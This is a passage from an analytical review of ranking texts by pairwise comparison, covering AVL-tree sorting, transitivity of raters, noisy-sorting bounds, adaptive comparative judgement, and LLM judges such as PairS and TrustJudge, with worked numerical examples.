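Marcoci and colleagues don't say how they settled these pairs. In a round robin, each rationale could get half a win. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), a survey of algorithms that learn from pairwise choices, points out that this is equivalent, on average, to tossing a coin. But a tree needs a winner, because it has to send a rationale left or right.

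If a coin toss settled disagreements between the two experts, the second expert did not make the comparisons more accurate. When the experts agree, either one alone would have given the same answer, and when they disagree, a coin toss is the same as picking one expert at random, which is how the single-rater tree seems to have worked. Always following the first expert is no better, because it just reproduces that expert's ranking. Under either rule, two-expert comparisons are no more accurate than single-expert ones, yet the reported correlations are 0.94 and 0.47, respectively.

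The most likely explanation is that the researchers settled each disagreement once and used the same winner in both the reference ranking and the two-expert tree. The tree would then agree with the reference on every comparison it made, while a single expert would disagree with it on about half of the disputed pairs. If so, the 0.94 shows that skipping pairs did little damage on these lists, but not whether a second expert makes a tree more reliable.

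The single-expert trees did worse than the single-novice trees, which is also strange. A randomly chosen expert should match the two-expert result on about 90% of pairs, and a novice should match the novice majority on 85%, so the expert trees should have lost less. The results may depend heavily on the order in which rationales entered the tree, and Marcoci and colleagues don't report averaging over many orders. They published their data and code, so others could repeat the test with thousands of random orders and a stated rule for ties.

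### Were the judgments transitive?

The case for using a tree depends on the raters' transitivity. Marcoci and colleagues report that 73.9% of the novices' triplets and 90.35% of the experts' were transitive, and conclude that transitivity generally holds. They cite higher figures for two earlier datasets of short arguments, 96.2% in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* and 99% in *Are You Convinced?* (Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues, 2019), whose raters chose the more convincing of two pieces of evidence from Wikipedia.

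If each set of three texts counts once, random choices are transitive 75% of the time. By that count, the novices' choices were slightly less transitive than chance, so there would be no basis for inferring any of their comparisons from the others.

The chance level is lower if one instead counts chains, meaning cases where A beats B and B beats C, and checks whether A also beats C. Three texts in a consistent order contain one chain, which passes, while three texts in a cycle contain three chains, which all fail. Random choices would then score 50%, and 73.9% would be well above chance.

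Marcoci and colleagues don't define a triplet, so their figures have two possible meanings:

| Way of counting | Coin flipping | Novices' triplets without a cycle | Experts' triplets without a cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each set of three texts once | 75% | 73.9% | 90.4% |
| Each chain once | 50% | 89.5% | 96.6% |

The agreement between raters gives a rough check. If raters err independently and equally often on every pair, the transitive share should be halfway between their agreement rate and 100%, which is 85% for novices and 90.5% for experts. Under the first way of counting, the experts' figure matches almost exactly, but the novices' figure is 11 points too low. The three-novice tree's correlation of 0.91 also makes it hard to believe that novices' judgments were no more transitive than random choices. Counting by chains gives more plausible results for novices, but only the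 original analysis can settle the question.

The comparison with the earlier datasets depends on whether Marcoci and colleagues counted chains or triplets. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* defines transitivity in terms of chains, but it must have counted each triplet once. It reports that 96.2% of its 892 triplets were transitive, which leaves 34 failures. In a chain count, every cycle would add three failures, and 34 is not a multiple of three. Gleize and colleagues also count triplets that form a complete order, with one text best, one in the middle and one worst. If Marcoci and colleagues counted chains, their experts were about as transitive as the raters in the first of these datasets.

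They attribute their lower figures to longer arguments and the novices' lack of expertise. Argument length may matter, but the raters in both earlier datasets were also crowd workers. Two differences in design probably explain more.

Both earlier datasets used many more raters per pair, about 16 in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* and up to ten in the study by Gleize and colleagues. More raters per pair make the results more transitive, even if the raters are no more accurate. If each rater picks the better text 70% of the time, 79% of triplets are transitive with one rater per pair, 83% with the majority of three, and 95% with the majority of 15.

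Both also left out close pairs. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* used only pairs whose individual quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at least 0.2. In any triplet where raters judged all three pairs, the best and worst arguments were therefore at least 0.4 apart. Gleize and colleagues dropped every pair where fewer than 60% of raters chose the same text. A tree can't leave out close pairs, because building it requires a result for every comparison, and those comparisons always include the closest pairs. We therefore can't use the 96.2% and 99% figures to predict how transitive the tree's comparisons will be.

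### When the tree saves work

Marcoci and colleagues estimate that ranking 100 texts takes 1,993 ratings with the tree, compared with 4,950 for a round robin. For 1,000 texts the figures are 29,897 and 499,500. The tree figures equal 3n log2(n): three raters for each of n log2(n) comparisons. The round-robin figures assume one rater. This is a reasonable comparison, since these two designs had similar correlations with the reference ranking, but the tree needs fewer ratings only on long lists:

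| Texts | Tree, three raters | Round robin, one rater | Round robin, three raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 59 | 21 | 63 |
| 16 | 192 | 120 | 360 |
| 31 | 461 | 465 | 1,395 |
| 100 | 1,993 | 4,950 | 14,850 |
| 1,000 | 29,897 | 499,500 | 1,498,500 |

The tree needs fewer ratings than a single-rater round robin once a list reaches 31 texts, but no list in the experiment had more than 18. On those lists the tree needed more ratings and did no better, averaging 0.91 against the round robin's 0.92. The tree needs fewer ratings than the three-rater round robin, which produced the reference ranking, once a list reaches seven texts.

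The formula somewhat overstates the number of comparisons the tree needs, because the first texts enter a small tree and need few comparisons. The seven outputs above took 11 comparisons, while n log2(n) gives almost 20. But any method needs at least log2(n!) comparisons on average, because n texts have n! possible orders and each answer rules out half of the remaining orders at best. With three raters per comparison, that comes to 133 ratings for 16 texts, still more than the 120 of a single-rater round robin. Even an ideal sorting method would not match the round robin until there were 19 texts.

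Asking the third rater only when the first two disagree would save more ratings without changing the results, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. At the novices' agreement rate, each comparison would take an average of 2.3 ratings instead of three, which would lower the estimate for 100 texts from 1,993 ratings to about 1,520.

The savings in time would be smaller than the savings in ratings, because the tree mostly removes quick decisions between texts that a rater has already read, and someone still has to read every text at least once. The tree also requires each text's comparisons to be made in order, because each answer determines the next comparison. A round robin has no such requirement, so hundreds of raters can work at the same time.

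The estimates for 100 and 1,000 texts are also extrapolations. They cover the number of ratings but not the quality of the ranking, which Marcoci and colleagues tested only on short lists. A text in a longer list goes through more comparisons, any of which could misplace it. The experiment did not test the alternative of collecting the same 1,993 ratings on random pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

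### How one wrong answer spreads

In the example with seven outputs, suppose the judge's only mistake is preferring D to A when A arrives. This sends A to the right of D. The judge then prefers A to F, so A lands between D and F. The final ranking is B, C, D, A, E, F, G.

A has dropped from first place to fourth. The judge gave one wrong answer, but the ranking now has three pairs in the wrong order, because the tree also places B and C above A by inference. Once A is below D, the judge never compares it with B or C, so later judgments can at best place it directly below D.

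The same mistake does much less harm in a round robin. A still beats the other five outputs and shares first place with B, while C and D share third. The mistake also creates detectable cycles, such as A over B, B over D, and D over A, whereas the judgments in the tree are all consistent with the wrong ranking.

When the root is in the middle of the list, a mistake there can move an output by up to half the list, and a mistake one level lower by up to a quarter. A mistake at the last comparison usually moves it one place. Mistakes made while the tree is still small can move an output further. If the worst output arrives first, the best arrives second, and the judge reverses them, the best output finishes last even if every later judgment is correct.

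Inserting a new output into a balanced tree of 100 may take about seven successive judgments. If a single rater is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all seven judgments are right with probability 0.9^7, or 48%. The majority of three such raters is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all seven right to 82%. With raters who are 80% accurate, the chance is 21% for a single rater and 46% for a majority of three.

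This helps explain the difference between one and three novices in the experiment. A single novice matched the majority about 85% of the time, so when a rationale needed four comparisons, the novice had only a 52% chance of matching the majority on all of them. In the round robin, the same novice compared each rationale with all 14 to 17 others. Those votes together decided its place, and errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

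These calculations treat every pair as equally hard. Busa-Fekete and colleagues instead give each pair its own probability and measure its difficulty by how close that probability is to one half. Suppose a list follows the Bradley-Terry model and the judge orders neighbours correctly 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. For outputs eight places apart, the odds are 1.5^8 to 1, and the judge is right 96% of the time. Most mistakes at the root then involve outputs that rank close to the one at the root, so those outputs don't move far. Assuming equal accuracy therefore overstates the risk of large moves. It also understates the number of small ones, because placing an output requires comparing it with its neighbours, and those comparisons are the hardest.

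The calculation for three raters is also optimistic because it assumes that they err independently. If all three favor long texts, they will make the same mistake and a majority vote will not correct it. Repeating a question to an LLM judge does not help either if the judge gives the same answer each time.

### Sorting with unreliable comparisons

Computer scientists have worked out how many comparisons it takes to sort a list when some answers are wrong. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, study the case where each answer is wrong with the same probability p, independently of all the others. They prove that, for long lists, the number of comparisons needed to find the exact order with a probability of error that shrinks towards zero is approximately

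(1 / I(p) + 1 / ((1 - 2p) log2((1 - p) / p))) × n log2(n),

where I(p) = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 - p) log2(1 - p). I(p) is the amount of information in one answer, measured in bits. An answer that is always right carries one bit, one that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and a coin flip carries none. No method can do with substantially fewer comparisons, and Gu and Xu show that this number is enough.

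| Accuracy of each answer | Multiple of n log2(n) | Comparisons for 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.28 | about 1,510 |
| 80% | 4.43 | about 2,940 |
| 70% | 10.47 | about 6,960 |

The formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists, so the last column is a rough guide. By this estimate, 1,993 ratings would be enough to sort 100 items perfectly with 90% accurate raters, but not with 80% accurate raters. With 70% accurate raters, a perfect sort would take more than the 4,950 comparisons in a complete single-rater round robin, which would also fail to recover the exact order.

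An AVL tree with three raters doesn't have this guarantee, even if each rater is 90% accurate. It makes around 600 majority decisions for 100 items, and 2.8% of these, or about 17, will be wrong. Longer lists produce more wrong decisions, because they need more decisions and the tree still uses only three raters for each.

A better allocation of ratings could reduce both the number of ratings needed and the chance of error. Gu and Xu give a formula for noisy binary search, which places one new item in a list that is already in order. With 100 items and 90% accurate answers, the formula gives about 15 comparisons for a 5% chance of error. The tree with three raters needs up to 21 ratings for the same task and fails 18% of the time.

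All of this assumes that repeating a comparison gives a fresh, independent answer with the same accuracy. With real raters, repeated comparisons recover the order the raters tend towards, including any preferences they share. Even that order may be impractical to recover for texts of nearly equal quality. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that if two options each win half the time, no finite number of comparisons can show which is better.

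### Adaptive pairing in schools

Exam boards and schools also rank essays by having teachers compare them in pairs. Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) estimates a score for each essay from the judgments so far, then pairs essays with similar scores for the next round. The results of these comparisons are the hardest to predict, so each one adds more information than comparing a random pair would. Later rounds compare each essay with different ones, so its score can recover from a mistaken loss, unlike a text's position in an AVL tree.

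ACJ studies have reported very high reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Conventional marking typically reaches 0.6 to 0.7.

The usual reliability figure for ACJ is calculated from the same judgments as the ranking. It estimates the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between essays. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average error variance is 0.12, the reliability is (4 - 0.12)/4, or 0.97. So if the choice of pairs spreads the scores out without a proportional rise in the estimated error, the reliability figure rises even though the ranking is no better.

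In 2015 Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, used simulations to argue that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability in this way. In a simulation the researcher sets each essay's true quality, so they can compare the reported reliability with how well the scores match the truth. Bramley and Chris Wheadon, of the comparative-judgement company No More Marking, also took up the question in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, which they presented at a conference that year.

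Suppose an essay wins its first comparison by luck. It now has a high score, so its next opponents are other winners. It rarely meets the weaker essays that might beat it and expose the mistake, and any further win counts for more because its opponents also have high scores. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn more generally that estimates of how often one option beats another may be biased when earlier results determine which pairs to compare next.

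An AVL tree is an extreme case because all the judgments agree with the final ranking, even if the judge flips coins. With no upsets in the judgments, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would spread the outputs' scores as far apart as the software allowed, although the judge had seen no difference between the outputs.

Supporters of ACJ have partly accepted the criticism. Alastair Pollitt, who developed the method, replied in 2015 with a paper on how to simulate ACJ properly. Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, accepts that Bramley's work identified a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm, but says it arises under certain conditions. In *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, the company behind the ACJ software RM Compare credits Bramley's critique with improving the product and tells users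 that the results are now "genuinely reliable", though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) still describe research on ACJ as consistently showing high reliability.

A better test is to have separate groups of judges rank the same essays. Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello did this with 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, one group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs and another judged random pairs, so every essay got two separate scores. Their work left it uncertain whether adaptive pairing makes rankings more reliable. The AVL tree could be tested the same way, by building it a second time with new raters and a new order of arrival, then checking how well the two rankings agree.

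## Scores, ties and forced choices on the same outputs

An AVL tree requires a winner from every comparison, but a judge could also score each output separately or declare a tie. Comparing these response formats on the same outputs can show the benefits and drawbacks of forcing a choice.

### An LLM judge with too few scores

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and have an LLM judge pick the best one, which is called best-of-N selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well this works when the judge scores each response separately. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, and four responses to each prompt from Llama models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from an earlier project, which are also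 only a proxy for true quality.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, while the reference scores tied 16% of the time. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the final choice among them was random.

Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible gain over random selection that a judge achieves. If random picks average 0.74 in quality and the best responses average 0.90, a judge whose picks average 0.82 recovers half of the gain. Selecting by GPT-5's scores recovered 21%.

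The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, a judge can get a fair overall correlation by recognising which prompts drew good responses in general. This doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt.

### What comparison recovered

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. It could answer A, B or TIE, but the instructions allowed a tie only if the responses were "truly indistinguishable", so this was close to a forced choice.

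| Format | Tie rate | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties as half | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The tie rate is the share of pairs for which GPT-5 gave no winner. "Agreement without ties" is how often GPT-5 picked the response with the higher reference score, leaving out ties in either. The next column counts each of GPT-5's ties as half right, because a developer who picks between two tied responses at random will be right half the time. Recovery here is for choosing between two responses, which is easier than choosing among four.

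Agreement without ties rose by only six points, so most of the gain came from pairs that had tied on scores. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared these responses directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so it could tell most of them apart.

The size of the gain is less certain. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately bad, which raised the recovery figures. Landesberg also doesn't report showing each pair in both orders, so position bias may have affected some choices.

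GPT-5 also rarely called two responses equal when comparing them directly. If the tie rates cover all 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's scores and the reference scores both tied on about 520 pairs. GPT-5 declared about 270 ties in the direct comparisons, and about 77 of those were among the 3,662 pairs above. At most about 200 ties could therefore be among the 520 pairs, so GPT-5 picked a winner in at least 320 of them.

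The advantage of comparison did not clearly carry over to choosing among four responses. Landesberg tested a full round robin, which takes six comparisons per prompt, against four separate scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with scores | Recovery with round robin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The round robin did worse with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, though, and the 79.8% is hard to reconcile with the 21% that GPT-5's scores recovered on the main set. In a separate analysis of 3,741 prompts, however, comparisons recovered 51.3% and scores 20.7%. Most of those prompts had only some of the six comparisons. A knockout tournament would need only three comparisons for four responses, but Landesberg did not test one.

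Better scoring can also reduce ties. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, the newer GPT-5.2 tied on only 24.8% of pairs, and its scores recovered 69.4%. But breaking a tie helps only if whatever breaks it reflects quality. Averaging five scores from the original judge cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts, yet raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Lawyers using rubrics and forced choices

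*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring with forced choice on legal work, which usually has no answer key. The researchers took 30 tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for jurors, from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. They instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including precision and analytical depth, and used the intended order of quality as their standard.

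The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one response at each level and either scored all three with a rubric, which awards and deducts points for specific features, or made a forced choice for each of the three possible pairs. The same group of lawyers worked on the same tasks, but the format alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), an announcement by the company that recruited most of the lawyers, describes this less accurately as "the same experts on the same items".

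| Measure | Rubric | Forced choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-quality response came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rho with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

For the first row, the researchers counted equal rubric scores as half correct. The correlations look much stronger than the percentages because they pool many lawyers' judgments. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 forced choices per task. If 17 independent judges are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The 0.908 correlation therefore reflects how well lawyers perform as a group. Individual lawyers still picked the weaker response in about a third of comparisons.

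Length may explain much of the lawyers' success. The higher-quality response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the forced-choice pairs, so a judge who always picked the longer text would have chosen correctly far more often than the lawyers did. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker response in 300 pairs with a newly generated, longer version. When the original lawyers judged these pairs again, the excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

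The researchers split the original result into an advantage from length, L, and an advantage from everything else, Q, both in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q - L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With length balanced, the excellent response would win only 57% of the time. This calculation assumes the new versions differ from the old ones only in length. But a longer legal memo may also contain more useful analysis, so the 13.3 points may not all be bias.

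Lawyers with more experience followed the intended order less often. Those with up to three years of practice chose the higher-quality response 74.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. Senior lawyers may have been worse at recognising the intended differences, or less impressed by length.

The weak rubric scores don't show that scoring in general is unreliable. The rubrics limited lawyers to particular criteria, while the forced choices let them consider anything, so the two groups answered slightly different questions. On a single criterion, about three-quarters of comparisons between responses from different levels were ties. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might have done better. Landesberg's experiment tests the response format more cleanly because its scoring and comparison instructions named similar criteria.

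The researchers also tested eight LLM judges, and all of them recovered the intended order better with forced choices. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rubric's deductions were part of the problem. Better responses earned more points but also lost more, possibly because longer texts gave the judge more to penalise. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores matched the intended order much better.

### Speed and the use of scales

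A forced choice asks a simple question, and the lawyers answered it in less than half the time that a rubric score took. But ranking a long list takes many more comparisons than scores. At the lawyers' median speeds, and with one judgment at each step, 100 outputs would take roughly:

| Method | Judgments | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric scores | 100 | 8 hours |
| AVL tree | about 600 | 19 hours |
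| Round robin | 4,950 | 158 hours |

At these speeds, a round robin is faster than scoring only for lists of up to five outputs. Lawyers would probably speed up as they reread the same texts, so the comparison methods might take somewhat less time than this suggests.

Forced choice also avoids disagreement about how to use a scale. One lawyer might give good work 60 points and another 80, so a difference between two scores can come from the lawyers rather than the work. This matters when different people score different outputs, which is common with long lists. Such disagreement probably doesn't explain the poor rubric results in JudgmentBench, because each lawyer scored all three levels and a harsh lawyer would have lowered all three scores.

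### Two equally good outputs

When outputs A and B are equally good, a forced choice between them records only noise or position bias. If the experimenter always shows A first, repeating the question can make a biased preference for A look reliable. Forced choices among near-equal outputs can also produce cycles.

A tie option lets the judge say that A and B are equal, but it also lets the judge avoid hard decisions. Suppose a judge who is forced to choose picks the better output in 70% of hard pairs. If the judge calls all of those pairs ties and the winners are then chosen at random, the better output wins only about 50% of the time. Forcing a choice therefore helps whenever the judge is right more than half the time, although the answer no longer shows that the pair was close.

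A recorded tie can also hide position bias. Researchers often show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the answers conflict. Under this rule, a judge who always picks the first output gets a tie on every pair, just like a judge who finds all the outputs equal.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, propose using the probabilities that an LLM judge assigns to its possible answers. They add the probabilities from both orders and choose the answer with the highest total:

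| Order | A is better | Tie | B is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shown first | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| B shown first | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Total | 105 | 15 | 80 |

In this example the judge picks A in one order and B in the other, so the usual rule would record a tie, but A has the higher total. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the full TrustJudge method reduced the share of response sets with broken transitivity from 15.2% to 4.4%.

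Wang and colleagues found that most violations of transitivity involved ties. For example, a judge might call A equal to B and B equal to C but prefer C to A. They count this as an inconsistency, but an accurate judge can produce the same pattern. If A, B and C have qualities of 70, 73 and 76, and the judge notices only differences of at least five points, A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A.

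They also count a conflict between scores and comparisons whenever two responses have equal scores but one wins the comparison. By that definition, almost all of the 3,662 tied pairs in Landesberg's experiment would count as conflicts, even though most of the comparisons picked the better response. Part of the conflict rate therefore comes from coarse scores rather than contradictory judgments.

A search tree needs a rule for ties. One rule is to store tied outputs at the same node and treat them as equal from then on. In the example with qualities of 70, 73 and 76, if B arrives first, A and C both tie with it and all three share a node, although the judge would have preferred C to A. If A arrives first and C second, the tree ranks C above A, and B then joins A at the root. The ranking depends on the order of arrival even though the judge has made no mistakes.

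Tossing a coin for each tie keeps the outputs separate, but random results are then used to fill in other comparisons in the tree. Asking another judge first would reduce the number of coin tosses but require more judgments.

Public leaderboards that rank chat models from pairwise votes also have to decide how to count ties. The basic Bradley-Terry model has only wins and losses, so one can either count a tie as half a win for each side or leave it out. These choices can give very different results:

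| Votes for X, ties, votes for Y | X's share with ties as half | X's share without ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 0, 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 20, 80, 0 | 60% | 100% |

In the second row, X never lost, but counting each tie as half a win makes it look as if it loses 40% of the time. Leaving ties out makes X look unbeatable, although most voters saw no difference. Extended versions of the model avoid both problems by treating a tie as a third outcome that is more likely when two strengths are close. But they still treat every tie as a sign of similar quality, even when the voter just wanted to avoid a hard decision.

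### When several answers are defensible

Two outputs can also differ greatly without either being clearly better. If one answer is thorough and the other concise, which is more helpful depends on what the reader needs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this problem rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "forced choice" for any question where a rater must select exactly one option, even if one of the options is a tie. As an alternative, they let raters select every option they consider reasonable.

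Consider two groups of 100 raters who compare A and B:

| | Only A is reasonable | Only B is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choices for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Second group | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

In the second group, half of the 80 raters who accept both answers pick A when they have to choose. Both groups then split 60 to 40. But the first group really disagrees, while everyone in the second group accepts A and most also accept B. Forced choices can't distinguish the two cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the work, proves more generally that even if raters make no mistakes, their forced choices reveal which answers they find reasonable only if the options cover every combination a rater might accept. Here, adding the option "both are reasonable" would be enough.

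When researchers use people's forced choices to test an LLM judge, the judge can disagree with people on most pairs even though both find the same answers acceptable. For example, people might usually pick the more concise of two acceptable answers, while the judge picks the more thorough one.

In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues tested five LLMs as judges of whether online comments were toxic. They selected the LLM that agreed most often with the majority of human raters, then checked how often each LLM's decisions to allow or block a comment matched those implied by all the answers that raters would find reasonable. The selected LLM matched in 55% of cases and the best one in 84%.

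These figures depend on an assumption, because the raters had given only forced choices. The researchers assumed that 30% of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method selected the best LLM. The case study also used ratings of single comments, so it doesn't measure how often rating indeterminacy would change a ranking built from pairwise choices.

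Simulations in the same work suggest that a complete set of options can save human effort. The LLM judges selected using one rating per item and a complete set were about as good as those selected using three ratings per item and an incomplete set.

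## Sorting texts with a language model as judge

An LLM judge can make thousands of comparisons without getting tired, and many calls can run at the same time. But the model processes both texts again on every call, so an easy pair takes about as much computation as a hard one. Skipping easy pairs therefore saves more with an LLM than with people, who decide quickly between texts they have already read.

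Showing each pair in both orders exposes position bias but doubles the number of calls. The answer probabilities that TrustJudge uses can also show how unsure a judge is. The model would usually answer "A" whether its probability for A was 52%, which is close to a coin flip, or 98%, which is a clear preference.

Sorting algorithms can use all this, but they still infer the results of skipped comparisons by transitivity. One wrong answer can therefore put a text far out of place, as in the AVL tree.

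### Merge sort with several candidate orders

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) introduced a sorting method called PairS (pairwise-preference search). Liu, Zhou and colleagues had first tried adjusting a model's scores so that it gave each grade as often as human raters did. This reduced the average error from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but increased it from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries. Because the adjustment didn't reliably bring the scores closer to human judgments, they turned to pairwise comparisons.

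The simple version of PairS is a merge sort. It combines single texts into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted fours, and so on. To merge two sorted lists, the judge compares the top text of each. The winner moves to the new list, and the judge compares the loser with the next text from the winner's old list. Once one list is empty, the rest of the other goes onto the end of the new list without further comparisons. For summaries, the prompt contains the source text, two summaries, and the question of which is more coherent. The judge may answer only A or B.

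Suppose the judge has ranked A above B, and PairS now has to merge C into this list. The judge's probabilities are:

- A over B: 90%
- B over C: 95%
- C over A: 55%

The judge's more likely answers form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. Merge sort has already put A ahead of B when it compares C with A. C wins narrowly and goes first, and A and B follow without another call. The result is C, A, B, even though the judge would pick B over C 95% of the time.

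The full version of PairS keeps both options open after a narrow win. If A goes first instead, the judge compares B with C and strongly prefers B, which gives A, B, C. PairS then scores each order by multiplying the probabilities for neighbouring texts:

- C, A, B: 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50
- A, B, C: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86

It chooses A, B, C, which contradicts only the judge's weakest preference. This took one more call than merge sort.

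Computer scientists call this a beam search, and the beam size is the largest number of candidate orders the search keeps. Liu and colleagues used a beam size of 1,000 in their main experiments. To save calls, PairS considers both options only when the judge is unsure. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which with natural logarithms is

uncertainty = -p ln(p) - (1 - p) ln(1 - p),

where p is the probability of one of the two answers. The maximum is 0.69, at p = 0.5. With the threshold of 0.6 from the main experiments, PairS keeps both options when p is between about 29% and 71%.

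Scoring an order by its neighbouring pairs is itself a shortcut that avoids comparing every pair. Liu and colleagues justify it by assuming that the probabilities for distant pairs follow from those for the pairs between them. But under their formula, the probability that the judge picks A over C is at most the average of the probabilities for A over B and B over C. If those are 70% and 80%, the formula allows at most 75% for A over C, while the Bradley-Terry model gives 90%. The score is therefore better seen as a practical rule than as the result of a realistic model of the judge.

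### Agreement with human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested PairS on three collections that people had already rated. News Room has 60 news articles with seven summaries each, SummEval has 100 articles with 16 summaries each, and HANNA has 1,056 short stories. The table shows Spearman's rho between the rankings and the human ratings for coherence, first when the model scored each text separately and then with the full version of PairS:

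| Judge | News Room, scores | News Room, PairS | SummEval, scores | SummEval, PairS | HANNA, scores | HANNA, PairS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

These are 2024 results from models that are now several generations old, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well current judges would do. The comparison between formats is more useful. PairS did better in 11 of the 12 cases, although the gains were small for the two 7B models on SummEval and HANNA.

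Comparisons did worse than scores for some models when the texts hardly differed. On SummEval, people also rated whether each summary was factually consistent with the article, and 86.7% of summaries got the top grade. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.49, and its PairS rankings at 0.45. In most pairs, both summaries had the same human rating, so the forced choices added distinctions absent from the human ratings.

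Keeping several candidate orders helped some judges much more than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation on SummEval rose from 0.35 with merge sort to 0.42 with the beam search, but GPT-4 Turbo's stayed at 0.53. Liu and colleagues think GPT-4 Turbo was more transitive, so merge sort already found an order close to the best one.

The beam search also needs more calls. For the 1,056 stories, Liu and colleagues compared three versions with a beam size of 100:

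| Version | Mistral 7B, calls | Mistral 7B, rho | Llama 2 7B, calls | Llama 2 7B, rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge sort | 9,762 | 0.304 | 9,065 | 0.304 |
| Beam search | 24,733 | 0.320 | 24,006 | 0.311 |
| Beam search on 100 stories, binary search for the rest | 7,571 | 0.293 | 7,438 | 0.295 |

A round robin would take 557,040 comparisons, and even the beam search made fewer than 5% of them. But the beam search took about two and a half times as many calls as merge sort for a gain of 0.016 or less. When Liu and colleagues sorted 200 of the stories ten times with Mistral 7B, the correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across runs, so a gain this small could be luck.

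They use this variation between runs as a measure of transitivity. A judge that always gives the same answer about a pair and never produces a cycle will produce the same ranking from any starting order, though that ranking can still be wrong. Variation is therefore a sign of cycles or random answers. On SummEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard deviation with merge sort was only 0.006, but that is for an average over 100 articles. If the errors on different articles are independent, the standard deviation for a single article would be about ten times as large, or 0.06.

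Liu and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities from both presentation orders raised every correlation they tested, but it doubled the number of model calls. Mistral 7B gained the most, going from 0.26 to 0.33 on SummEval, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.37 to 0.39. GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, which makes them a poor measure of its uncertainty, and averaging changes them less.

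### Sorting against random pairs

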